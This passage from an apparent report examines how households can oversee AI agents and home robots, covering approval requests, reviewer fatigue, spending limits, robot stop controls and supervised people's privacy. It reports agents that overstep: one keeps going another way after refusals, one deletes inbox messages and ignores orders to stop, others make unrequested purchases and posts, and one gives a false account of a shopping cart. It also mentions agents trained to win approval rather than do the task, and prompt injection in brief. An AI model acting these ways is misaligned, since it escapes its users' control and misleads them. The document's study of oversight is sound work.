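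Refusing a request does not always stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software worker said that after they refused several requests, the agent continued another way. The worker could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Similarly, if a father refuses to let an agent buy his son a violent game, it might look for a free one. A request should therefore let the user either reject the proposed method or end the task.

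Confirmation also gives some protection against instructions that an attacker has hidden in messages an assistant reads.

### What current assistants ask about

Products differ widely in what they ask users to approve, even when they come from the same company. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on a remote computer, they could not set permissions for that browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail there without asking. A user who is accustomed to approving actions in chat mode could reasonably expect to be asked in agent mode too.

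Each permission in Anthropic's Claude chatbot could be set to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". Under "needs approval", the chatbot still created an email draft without asking, because software had classified the researchers' instructions as implying permission. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user would not expect this from the name of the setting. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers could not withdraw a session's access to a folder after granting it. That is a serious fault in a household product, because a son who gives an agent access to his mother's files to find one insurance letter should be able to withdraw that access afterwards.

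Anthropic has since moved further away from asking users for approval. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Software checks each action and lets safe ones go ahead. If it blocks a risky one, Claude looks for another way to do the task. Many people who use Claude at home will therefore see far fewer approval requests unless they change the setting.

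### Requests that people can judge

An approval request protects people only if they can tell a good action from a bad one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge the action, often because it showed a computer command but not its effect on the files.

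A household agent could make the same mistake by asking permission to "modify calendar" when it plans to cancel Tuesday's appointment with the heart specialist. For a purchase, the user needs to see the item, the seller, the full price and whether the seller accepts returns. Before the agent unlocks a door, the user needs to know who is outside and how long the door will stay unlocked.

An agent's description of its actions can be clear but wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company tried three tasks with Magentic-UI. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participants did much worse when they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.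 An approval request for a purchase should therefore take the items and price directly from the shop's checkout page rather than from the agent's account.

The researchers designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were.

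*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people supervising a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never made the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on tasks where they caught most of them. Someone booking a flight can make a similar mistake by carefully checking the date and price but not which of the city's airports the flight leaves from.

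Young children and people with severe dementia often cannot judge even a well-written request, so someone else has to answer it for them.

### How closely people check

The largest test of human approval comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in automating approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers to supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes software. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. This rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

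This fits habituation, in which people respond less to a warning each time they see it. But testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which would explain part of the fall. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so someone whose savings were at risk might check more carefully.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's requests in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them.

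Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. Household instructions are often vague enough to allow the same mistake. "Clear out my inbox" could mean archiving old newsletters or deleting everything. Anthropic does not recommend replacing careful human checks with the reviewer when the stakes are high.

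Software testing differs greatly from family life, so a smaller experiment may be a better guide to what happens at home. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 adults from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, described in plain language. The user's instructions required 11, and the other seven went beyond them. Those seven included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling, from which a burglar could learn that the house was empty.

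One group approved each action themselves. In the second group, software approved some actions and asked people about the rest. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule said whether the agent could always act, had to ask first or could never act.

| | Approved every action | Software decided first | Set their own rules |
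|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. They blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because there were only 18 requests and the descriptions were clear. About a third still let the agent buy the lounge pass, and a fifth let it announce the trip.

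Setting rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people rarely set firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. People who reviewed each action individually allowed only 40%. The experiment cannot show why, but people who had already set rules may have assumed that whatever the rules let through was safe. All three groups felt similarly in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a family actually controls an agent.

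Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since participants may have liked the idea of the lounge and weren't spending real money. Yan also assigned the last participants only to the group with rules, to make up its numbers, although the result was similar without them. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference between setting rules and approving every action remained statistically significant.

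Neither experiment shows how children or older adults would do. Yan recruited people aged 18 to 90 but did not compare age groups in the main results, and Anthropic's testers were professionals. A test with older adults could plant a few mistakes in their own weekly shopping and compare people with and without mild impairment. People who have bought the same groceries for 40 years might do better than these figures suggest.

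### Asking less often

An agent that asks for approval more often can be less safe if people stop reading after many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by comparing a reviewer who answers five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth. The second reviewer is so used to approving harmless actions that they approve a malicious one.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much asking for fewer approvals can help. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, one of which is harmful and could come at any point. A person who has to approve all 200 catches 17% of harmful actions during the first 50 requests and 5% after that, which averages 8%. Now suppose software picks out the ten riskiest actions for the person to review, and includes the harmful one 90% of the time. The person still catches 17% of the harmful actions they see, and so stops about 15% overall.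 That is nearly twice the share stopped when the person reviews everything, but about 85% of harmful actions still get through.

Asking people to approve larger decisions may help more than asking about each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single actions. Some of that gap is probably due to taste, because people can dislike a safe plan. But a plan is also something they can understand. A mother could approve "this week's groceries, up to $120, from our usual shop" with more thought than she would give to 30 separate items.

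In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every mark and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark badly.

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to interrupting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting the agent can work for a programmer who is watching the screen, but it helps much less for a family whose agent pays the bills overnight.

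### How agents weaken their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents also do lasting damage to people's ability to supervise, unlike fatigue, which wears off after a night's sleep. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. At home, a man who has let an agent handle his energy bills for three years may no longer know what a normal bill looks like.

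They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its agent on them, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent could then get better at getting approval without getting better at the task.

The proposed remedies fall into six groups. One group makes the user think before approving, for example by asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's suggestion. A shopper could type in the most they want to pay for a kettle before the agent shows them one. Another group reduces how much attention the user needs, by having software make routine checks or by grouping related actions for the user to review together. The other four are training, breaks and shifts, monitoring how well people supervise, and choosing supervisors who have the right skills and do not benefit from approving.

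Several of these need an employer, but a family could adapt the practice of planting known errors. Once a month, a shopping agent could propose a fake order for cat food to a household without a cat. If someone approved it, the app would cancel the order, explain the test and suggest a lower spending limit. This would directly measure how well people supervise the agent, but it would annoy them, and the company would have to keep the results from also being used to profile its customers.

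Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research and do not test these remedies on people who use agents. They admit that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent takes actions. People often adapt by removing the approval step. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off approval requests altogether or told it not to ask again about commands.

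### Limits that need less attention

A limit that works while nobody is looking avoids much of this problem. Families could use four kinds:

| Limit | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | No more than $150 a week | Many small, pointless purchases |
| Allowed list | Only the usual supermarket and pharmacy | Bad choices from a permitted shop |
| Delay | Orders go through after two hours unless someone cancels | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |
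| Easy reversal | Only goods that the shop will take back | Anything the family does not bother to return |

**Spending caps** limit the financial damage an agent can do. If the cap is $150 a week and someone checks the bank statement every four weeks, the agent can waste at most $600 before anyone has a chance to notice. Halving the cap or checking the statement twice as often halves that amount. Foolish purchases can still go through under a cap, so it suits a household that can afford to lose the full amount.

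**Allowed lists** work best when they are narrow. Yan found that broad categories such as "spend money" covered both actions that people wanted and ones they had not requested, so no single rule suited them all. A rule for one shop or one person is easier to decide in advance. It is also easier to enforce, because checking whether a shop is on a short list doesn't require judging which category something belongs to. When Yan used an AI model to sort software tools into categories, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

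**Delays** give people time to catch mistakes without having to answer every request. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions so that the user can cancel them. A longer delay would suit someone with mild dementia, because a chosen relative could check the day's orders each evening. But a delay helps only if the person checks carefully, and an evening check is too late for a prescription that has to arrive that afternoon.

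**Reversal** is the most forgiving of the four because people can notice the mistake afterwards. An agent can move emails to a bin that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them. However, it cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person, and relocking a door does not remove a stranger who has already come in.

Together these suggest a rough order in which the agent takes cheap, reversible actions on its own, within a cap, and costly but reversible ones after a delay. It should ask for approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, so that requests stay rare enough for people to read. I would not let an agent control the front door at all if the person inside is a young child or a confused adult.

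All of these limits should be enforced outside the agent, because the AI model may fail to follow instructions. Yan recounts the case of an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox without asking her, and did not stop when she told it to. A bank, by contrast, can refuse payments above the cap whatever the model does.

### Stopping a robot safely

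A shopping agent usually does nothing more once it is stopped. Switching off a robot or an insulin pump can be dangerous, so a robot's stop control has to leave it in what Article 14 calls a safe state.

Suppose a robot is helping a woman out of an armchair and someone presses stop when she is halfway up. If the motors lose power, the robot's arms go limp and she falls. If the robot freezes, she is stuck in a position she may not be able to hold for long. The safest response is usually to keep supporting her, lower her slowly back into the chair and then let go.

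A robot told to stop while carrying a pan of soup should stop walking, keep the pan level and put it down on the nearest clear surface. But if a child's finger is caught in its hand, it has to open the hand at once, even if that means dropping something. No single stopped position is safe in every case, so the robot has to take account of what it is holding and whom it is touching.

Any robot that walks on two legs could also fall on somebody if it suddenly lost power, and 1X's NEO weighs just under 66 pounds, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. Merritt (2025) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO lasts about four hours on a charge. The robot should therefore refuse to start a task that it may not have the power to finish.

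A stop control also has to be within reach. A button in a phone app is little help to someone whose phone is in another room, and it may not work if the internet connection fails. A large button on the robot and a spoken command would cover more situations. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) reviews research in which older people wanted to be able to switch a system off, and many preferred agents that let them decide whether to use a function.

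Everyone in the home should be able to stop a home robot, including a child who stops it for fun and a man with dementia who is frightened of it. If stopping is always safe, the worst result is an unfinished chore. Restarting it is riskier, so that could require a code.

The main international standard for such machines is ISO 13482, on the safety of personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers servant robots that move about and handle objects, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. It does not cover toys or medical devices. It sets requirements for stopping, speed, force and stability. It also distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which the robot's safety system can trigger.

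The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, and it dates from before language models controlled household robots. It is more useful for judging whether a robot's arm could crush a hand than whether the robot has misinterpreted an instruction such as "put the baby's bottle in the warmer". A buyer should ask which edition a robot meets, who checked, and whether the tests covered the tasks it will do at home, since passing a laundry-fetching test doesn't show that a robot can help someone out of a chair.

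### What NEO's remote operators do

Remote operation puts a trained person in control when a robot cannot manage alone. When the owner of a NEO robot books a 1X worker for a chore, the worker controls the robot's body through a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian technology magazine Computerra (2026). The owner has to authorise the session, in addition to using the no-go zones and blurring, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a Humanoid Home Robot*.

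At launch, 1X expected remote workers in the United States to do most of the tasks for its home robot, NEO. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried NEO in 2025 saw it do nothing on its own and found it slow and prone to errors, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. 1X uses the remotely operated sessions to train the robot, so the workers' share of tasks should shrink.

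For now, these workers mostly replace the AI instead of supervising it. One advantage is that a person guiding a robot's hands has to pay attention, whereas someone who only watches can drift off. If NEO improves and 1X gives each worker ten robots to watch, the company will face that problem too. Because sessions are scheduled, a worker booked for Thursday will also not see NEO knock over a lamp while working by itself on Tuesday.

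The owner's privacy controls limit what an operator can do in an emergency. Blurring a man's face may hide that he is in pain. If he falls in a bathroom that is off limits to the robot, the operator cannot send it to him. Households could reduce the problem by agreeing on exceptions beforehand, such as letting the operator send the robot in if the man calls for help.

1X hopes that its NEO robot will eventually help elderly parents and people with disabilities, but has said that these uses still need work, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. NEO can reportedly lift up to 154 pounds (OODA Loop), which is more than many older people weigh, so some families may be tempted to have it lift someone before anyone has shown that this is safe.

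People also have very little experience of NEO in real homes. By spring 2026, 1X was producing it at a factory in Hayward, California, as heise online reported, but in August the company was still planning its first deliveries to private customers. In October, TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) listed the robot among the year's best inventions. Until customers have lived with it for some months, buyers have to rely mostly on demonstrations and the company's promises.

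### Delay and lost connections

A remote operator sees everything slightly late. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react and the command takes 0.2 seconds to get back, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second will travel 35 centimetres before it receives the command. That is far enough to hit a toddler who has just reached for a pan. At a tenth of a metre per second, the hand would travel 7 centimetres.

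Slow movement therefore makes the robot safer, but it is not enough by itself. The robot also has to detect contact and stop without waiting for the operator, who should handle only decisions that can wait a second.

Connections also fail completely. A robot should detect this within a fraction of a second and never just repeat the last command. It should stop any pouring, put down what it is holding and tell the people in the room what has happened. If it is supporting someone, it has to finish lowering them without help. A robot should therefore not start a task remotely unless it can end that task safely by itself.

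1X or any other company could test this by cutting the connection at random moments during ordinary chores and counting spills, falls and collisions, with a weighted dummy in place of a person. These counts would be more useful to a family than an average connection speed.

When the connection returns, the operator should look around before moving anything. In two minutes, a child may have sat down behind the robot, or someone may have picked up the pan.

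## Autonomy and privacy of the supervised person

Anyone who can stop a robot, refuse a purchase or read a chat on someone else's behalf has power over that person as well as over the AI. Under human rights law, parents may use this power over their children but are expected to give it up gradually as the children mature. The legal presumption for adults is that they can decide for themselves, so anyone who wants to overrule them has to justify it.

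### Children's evolving capacities

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding their children "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The rights belong to the child, and parents help the child use them. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child monitors how governments apply the Convention. Its *Statement of the Committee on the Rights of the Child* (2023) says parents should move from direction to reminders and advice as a child learns more, and later to an exchange between equals. The statement sets no fixed age for this change, and it warns parents and governments against using a child's immaturity as an excuse for authoritarian control.

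In *General comment No. 25* (2021), the Committee applies the principle to digital technology. It says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities. It also says nobody should put children under digital surveillance routinely, indiscriminately or without their knowledge (or a parent's knowledge, if the child is very young), and anyone considering it should look for the least intrusive means. The Committee wants children to have a right to object, but mentions only commercial, educational and care settings, so it leaves open whether a teenager may object to a parent's monitoring.

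UNICEF's recent guidance puts more of the responsibility on companies and governments. The 2025 edition of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* sets ten requirements for AI, including safety, privacy and support for children's development, and adds material on AI companions. UNICEF's June 2026 brief, *When AI becomes a friend*, urges regulators to prevent harm instead of reacting to it, and to divide the work among governments, businesses, parents and teachers. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* calls parental controls necessary but argues that relying on them alone treats children as an afterthought.

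UNICEF Innocenti's *Growing with Rights* (2026) concludes that age alone is never an adequate measure of a child's capacities, because reasoning, self-control and social skills develop at different rates. It gives no age at which parents should stop checking, though it accepts that the law needs fixed age limits in some contexts. A chatbot company also needs them, since it cannot assess millions of children one by one. Age can reasonably set the starting point, as long as parents and children can adjust it.

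The Convention is a limited source of rules for chatbots. It directly binds only governments, not parents or companies, and the United States, home to the largest chatbot companies, is the only UN member that has not ratified it.

### Questions at 6, 12 and 16

Suppose a child asks a chatbot about health, sexuality or trouble at home. The principle of evolving capacities suggests roughly the following answers about who should know:

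| Age | Health | Sexuality | Trouble at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A parent hears the question and answers it | A parent knows, and the chatbot gives a short, true answer or suggests asking an adult | A trained person outside the home hears about any claim of violence |
| 12 | Questions about puberty stay private, but a parent learns of signs of serious danger | Questions stay private, but a safe adult learns of any sexual approach by an adult | The child gets a helpline, and a trained reviewer decides whether it is safe to tell a parent |
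| 16 | Questions stay private, including those about contraception, unless life is at risk | Questions stay private, unless someone is abusing or threatening the teenager | The teenager chooses whom to tell, unless someone is in immediate danger |

When a six-year-old asks an AI about a stomach ache, she loses little privacy if her mother overhears, and her mother can see whether she looks pale. But if the girl tells a toy that her father hits her, sending the transcript to his phone would be the worst response. The Committee recognises that privacy may be vital when a parent is the threat. So a parent is not always the right supervisor, even at the age when a child most needs supervision.

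Twelve is probably the hardest of the three ages. The Committee points out that competence develops unevenly, so a girl may understand periods well but not see why a man of 30 is flattering her. A single setting for 12-year-olds will be too strict for the first subject or too loose for the second. Showing parents only a list of topics is a compromise that can still do harm. A boy who wonders whether he is gay may not want his parents to see the word "sexuality" in a weekly summary.

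The case for confidentiality is strong at 16. The Committee wants governments to give children confidential access to health information and to let them use online counselling without a parent's consent. A general chatbot does not qualify as a counselling service, because the Committee expects trained people to provide counselling. But if a girl asks a chatbot where to find a clinic and her father receives the transcript, he learns something the clinic would have kept confidential.

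In Vietnam, a decree in force since May 2026 prohibits disclosing the personal information of a child aged seven or older without the consent of both the child and the parents, according to Digital Watch's *UNICEF warns of AI risks to child online safety*. A chatbot company could similarly ask both a child of about 12 and the parents before it shares a conversation that raises no serious concern.

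### An adult's right to decide

Many legal systems presume that an adult can make a decision until someone shows otherwise. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. An unwise decision is not enough to prove incapacity. If a widow with early dementia spends every evening with a companion chatbot, her daughter should check whether her mother understands that it is a machine and that a company may store what she tells it. The widow should decide for herself whether her evenings would be better spent at a choir.

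Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires governments to provide the support they may need to use it. This is the basis of supported decision-making, where a helper explains the options and the person chooses. A son who reads out a chatbot's suggestions about his mother's energy contract and asks which she prefers is supporting her. If he picks one himself and types the answer, he has decided for her, but the chatbot's record would look the same in both cases.

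The UN committee that monitors the disability convention argued in its first general comment, in 2014, that governments should abolish systems in which one person decides for another on the basis of "best interests". If nobody can establish what a person wants after a serious effort, the committee said, supporters should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. But Canada and Australia, among others, read Article 12 of the convention as allowing someone to decide on a disabled person's behalf in some circumstances.

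The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Suppose a woman with severe dementia tells her shopping agent to send her savings to a swindler who says he is her nephew. A guardian would refuse because the payment is bad for her. A supporter could also refuse, because the woman wants to help her nephew and the payment would not do that. The guardian and supporter would disagree if she wanted to give the money to her real nephew and the guardian considered him lazy.

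Robert Perske, an American who had worked as a chaplain in an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, made the classic argument against too much protection in a 1972 essay on the "dignity of risk". He argued that ordinary life involves risk, that people grow by taking risks, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". The man in Meng and colleagues' study who had to consult his family about his own decisions made much the same complaint. Supervisors tend to miss the harm of overprotection because they can see accidents but not the loss of skills through lack of practice.

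Perske had in mind risks such as travelling alone or holding a job. A man who takes the bus by himself may get lost, but buses aren't designed to stop passengers from getting off. Some companion chatbots flatter their users and discourage them from leaving, so a confused man left alone with one is making decisions under its influence. This is the best reply to Perske, though it supports changing the chatbot more than monitoring the man.

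### Soft paternalism and dementia that comes and goes

Soft paternalism is the view that we may interfere with a person's choice for their own good only if the choice is not truly voluntary, for instance because the person is confused, deceived or under pressure. Hard paternalism is the view that we may also overrule free and fully informed choices. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft version most fully, but the standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is time, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose.

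Thongbue Wongbandue was in a similar position when he packed for New York to visit a woman who did not exist. Stopping him would not have denied him what he wanted, though telling him the truth in a way he could believe would have been better. If he had been visiting a real friend and had understood the journey, soft paternalism would not have given his family the right to stop him.

Lewy body dementia can make a person's thinking vary markedly within a day. George, a hypothetical man with the condition, is clear-headed most mornings and muddled most evenings. One evening he tells an AI agent to give $2,000 to an animal charity. Soft paternalism supports holding the payment overnight and asking him again after breakfast. If he still wants to give the money and can explain why, the payment should go through, even if his daughter thinks it's foolish.

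But George, though lucid, may have forgotten that he gave the charity $2,000 last week, which matters to him. The agent should show him the earlier payment before it asks. This is less intrusive than requiring his daughter's approval.

It is harder to decide what to do when a person's wishes change between morning and evening. One morning, George asks for the companion chatbot to switch off at nine because it keeps him awake. At nine that night, he begs to go on talking. Soft paternalism supports following the morning instruction if he can't weigh the decision at night, but his distress is real either way. His carer could let him finish the conversation and sit with him afterwards, then tell him the next morning what happened and ask whether he wants to keep the rule.

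When George no longer has clear mornings, soft paternalism permits others to step in but gives them little guidance on what to choose for him. Article 12 is more helpful then because it directs them to his will and preferences, including what he said when he was well.

Families can also exploit the theory, because a daughter who dislikes a choice can call it involuntary and treat the choice itself as proof. She should therefore need separate evidence of confusion, such as George being unable to say where the money is going. Feinberg thought that the graver and less reversible the risk, the more voluntary a choice had to be before others should leave it alone. By that standard, George needs a much clearer head to sell his home than to order biscuits.

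### How being watched does harm

Surveillance can hurt people even if the supervisor never overrules them, because it can stop them from asking for help. In a 2002 study, Reddy, Fleming and Swain asked 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking contraception. Fifty-nine per cent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections. Almost none of those girls said they would stop having sex.

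The girls were describing what they expected to do, and the study was about clinics rather than chatbots. But it shows how monitoring can take away help without removing the danger. A teenager who stops asking a monitored chatbot about contraception may ask a friend who knows less, or a chatbot with weaker safeguards. The Committee on the Rights of the Child similarly worries that careless monitoring may keep a child from contacting a helpline.

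The strongest argument for reading children's chats comes from cases like that of Adam Raine, who died at 16. His parents might have had months of warning if they had seen his chats, and saving his life mattered more than protecting his privacy. A prompt alert about suicide, however, would have given them the same warning without showing them his homework, friendships and everything else. The case therefore supports alerts more than transcripts, but only if the alerts arrive, and recent tests give parents little reason to assume they will. Parents who already know their son is in danger have a much better reason to read his chats than parents who are merely curious.

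Monitoring that works as intended can endanger the supervised person, because some relatives would use what they read to cause harm. If two parents are fighting over custody, a record of which one their daughter would rather live with gives either of them a reason to pressure her. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might ask a chatbot about shelters, and he could find her plan before she leaves. An older man may never ask whether his son is allowed to sell the house if the son sees every question.

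A record also creates risks from outside the family. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that hackers, identity thieves and people bringing lawsuits would want access to teenagers' stored conversations. Chatbot companies already keep many conversations, but a parental dashboard adds to the risk because it creates another login that someone can steal and gives the company a reason to keep chats that a teenager would have deleted.

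### What teenagers and older adults think of it

Children object to surveillance more than to protection. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh et al., 2018) analysed 736 public reviews of parental-control apps written by children and teenagers. Seventy-six per cent gave the app one star. Many reviewers said the apps were too restrictive and invasive and had damaged their relationship with their parents. People who write reviews are often angry, so the percentage is weak evidence of what teenagers in general think, but the complaints are still informative.

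Other evidence shows that many young people want adults to do more. The Committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries before it wrote its general comment. Some wanted more support from their parents, especially if the parents had been punitive or overly restrictive. UNICEF Innocenti describes an EU-wide consultation that seems to show growing demand for adults to set stricter limits on time online. It also cites a British survey in which three quarters of people aged 16 to 24 supported stronger regulation of social media to protect younger users. Wanting limits is compatible with wanting privacy, since a teenager can want an app to switch off at midnight without wanting anyone to read her messages.

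Older adults and their children often disagree about monitoring without knowing it. Berridge and Wetle's *Why Older Adults and Their Children Disagree About In-Home Surveillance Technology, Sensors, and Tracking* (2020) reports interviews with pairs of older Americans and their adult children about location tracking, home sensors and webcams. The children liked each technology more than their parents did. They also badly underestimated how well their parents could understand the devices and how much their parents wanted a say, and they expected to get their way in a disagreement. The study was small, but it suggests that adult children should not guess what monitoring their parents would accept when they can ask them.

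None of this research concerned chatbots. People may be less willing to share a conversation about their fears than their location, or they may mind less if software reads it. Researchers could find out by showing teenagers and older adults the same invented week of chats as an alert, a summary and a full transcript, and asking which they would let a relative see.

### EFF and the CHATBOT Act

In the United States, the argument over monitoring has centred on the CHATBOT Act. According to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill to Protect Kids on AI Chatbot Platforms*, the bill would require parents to manage chatbot use by children under 13 through a family account, and would make these accounts optional for teenagers. Teenagers would still need a parent's consent to use a chatbot.

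The fullest criticism is Mullin's (2026) *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for EFF. The Act would require companies to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations and tools to analyse them "at scale". Mullin objects that Congress would choose one highly invasive way to supervise teenagers, and that companies would have to build the same monitoring for users aged 8, 13 and 17. He notes that a 17-year-old does not need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or use Wikipedia. He also expects companies to check everyone's age more strictly to avoid liability.

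EFF's letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), argues that parents can and should set rules to suit each teenager, but that Congress should not set a restrictive default for all of them. It adds that the Supreme Court has recognised minors' own right to free speech. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the CHATBOT Act would lock in one product structure on the assumption that it fits every chatbot.

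The sponsors present the bill as requiring the tool but letting each family decide how to use it. Senator Ted Cruz argued that chatbots had left many parents "in the dark" and that Congress could put them back in control, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls the bill flawed but agrees that adjustable controls suit different families better than bans do. The committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

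The sponsors are right that offering parents a transcript does not force them to read it, but parents would not be entirely free to decline access, because a teenager's account would stay fixed at the most protective settings unless there was a family account. A mother who wanted to give her 17-year-old son more freedom would have to open one and get access to his conversations. Even if she never looked, he could not be sure of that. Congress could fix this by letting parents loosen the settings without getting the transcripts.

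EFF's alternative would leave parents who want family accounts to choose a service that offers them, but few parents have linked accounts when companies left it up to them. The bill would not solve that problem either. One of its supporters, the HSA Coalition, concedes in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that the safeguard still "rests on the vigilance of parents". Many parents also know little about what they would be supervising. In most of the countries UNICEF Innocenti (2026) surveyed, at least three in four parents or carers had never used AI, although the survey asked about older products such as Bing Chat and the share may have fallen since.

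### Tests for justified supervision

The Committee on the Rights of the Child asks for knowledge and the least intrusive means. Article 12 of the disability convention requires safeguards that are proportionate, last for the shortest time possible, come under regular independent review and guard against conflicts of interest. Together they suggest five tests for families and companies:

| Test | A 14-year-old who may be planning to meet a stranger | George, who is muddled in the evenings |
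|---|---|---|
| Least intrusive means | His mother asks him first, then reads only the chats about the meeting | The agent delays large payments until morning, and nobody reads his chats |
| Notice | She tells him what she will read and why | A card beside the tablet explains the delay |
| Limit in time | Her access ends after two weeks | A nurse reviews the delay every three months |
| A way to object | He can ask his aunt or a school counsellor to review it | He can ask an advocate to review it |
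| Check on the supervisor | The aunt can see which chats his mother opened | His niece can see every change his daughter makes |

The principle of least intrusive means requires a supervisor to try the milder step first, unless the danger leaves no time. Talking with the person comes before setting limits, limits before alerts, and alerts before reading transcripts. The order can change with the person, and the supervisor can learn their preference by asking. A teenager, for example, might prefer alerts about serious danger to a nightly ban.

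Advance notice has one exception. If telling the boy would make him leave tonight, his mother can read first and tell him once he is safe. A supervisor should not use this exception just because the person might be annoyed. One explanation is not enough for someone who forgets, so George needs a card he can see each evening.

The right to object should bring in somebody other than the supervisor. It should not be a veto, because a boy in danger could then cancel the protection he needs. The right matters most when a parent has no good reason. Extending it to families goes further than the Committee does, but it places little burden on parents with good reasons, who only have to explain them to a second adult.

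Families will not write any of this down, so companies should build the tests into their products. Access to a transcript could expire after 14 days unless the supervisor renews it, and the supervised person could see a list of who had opened what. The list might not be enough for a teenager who fears a parent, and the company would also need to offer a private way to contact a trained person outside the family.

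ChatGPT's linked accounts do well on the first two tests because parents cannot read the chats and the teenager must accept the invitation. They do badly on the last because the teenager cannot name a second adult. The CHATBOT Act's full record would fail the first test for most 17-year-olds. It could pass for a few if the parent had evidence of serious danger, had already tried an alert or a conversation, and lost access once the danger had passed.

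## What supervision costs in usefulness

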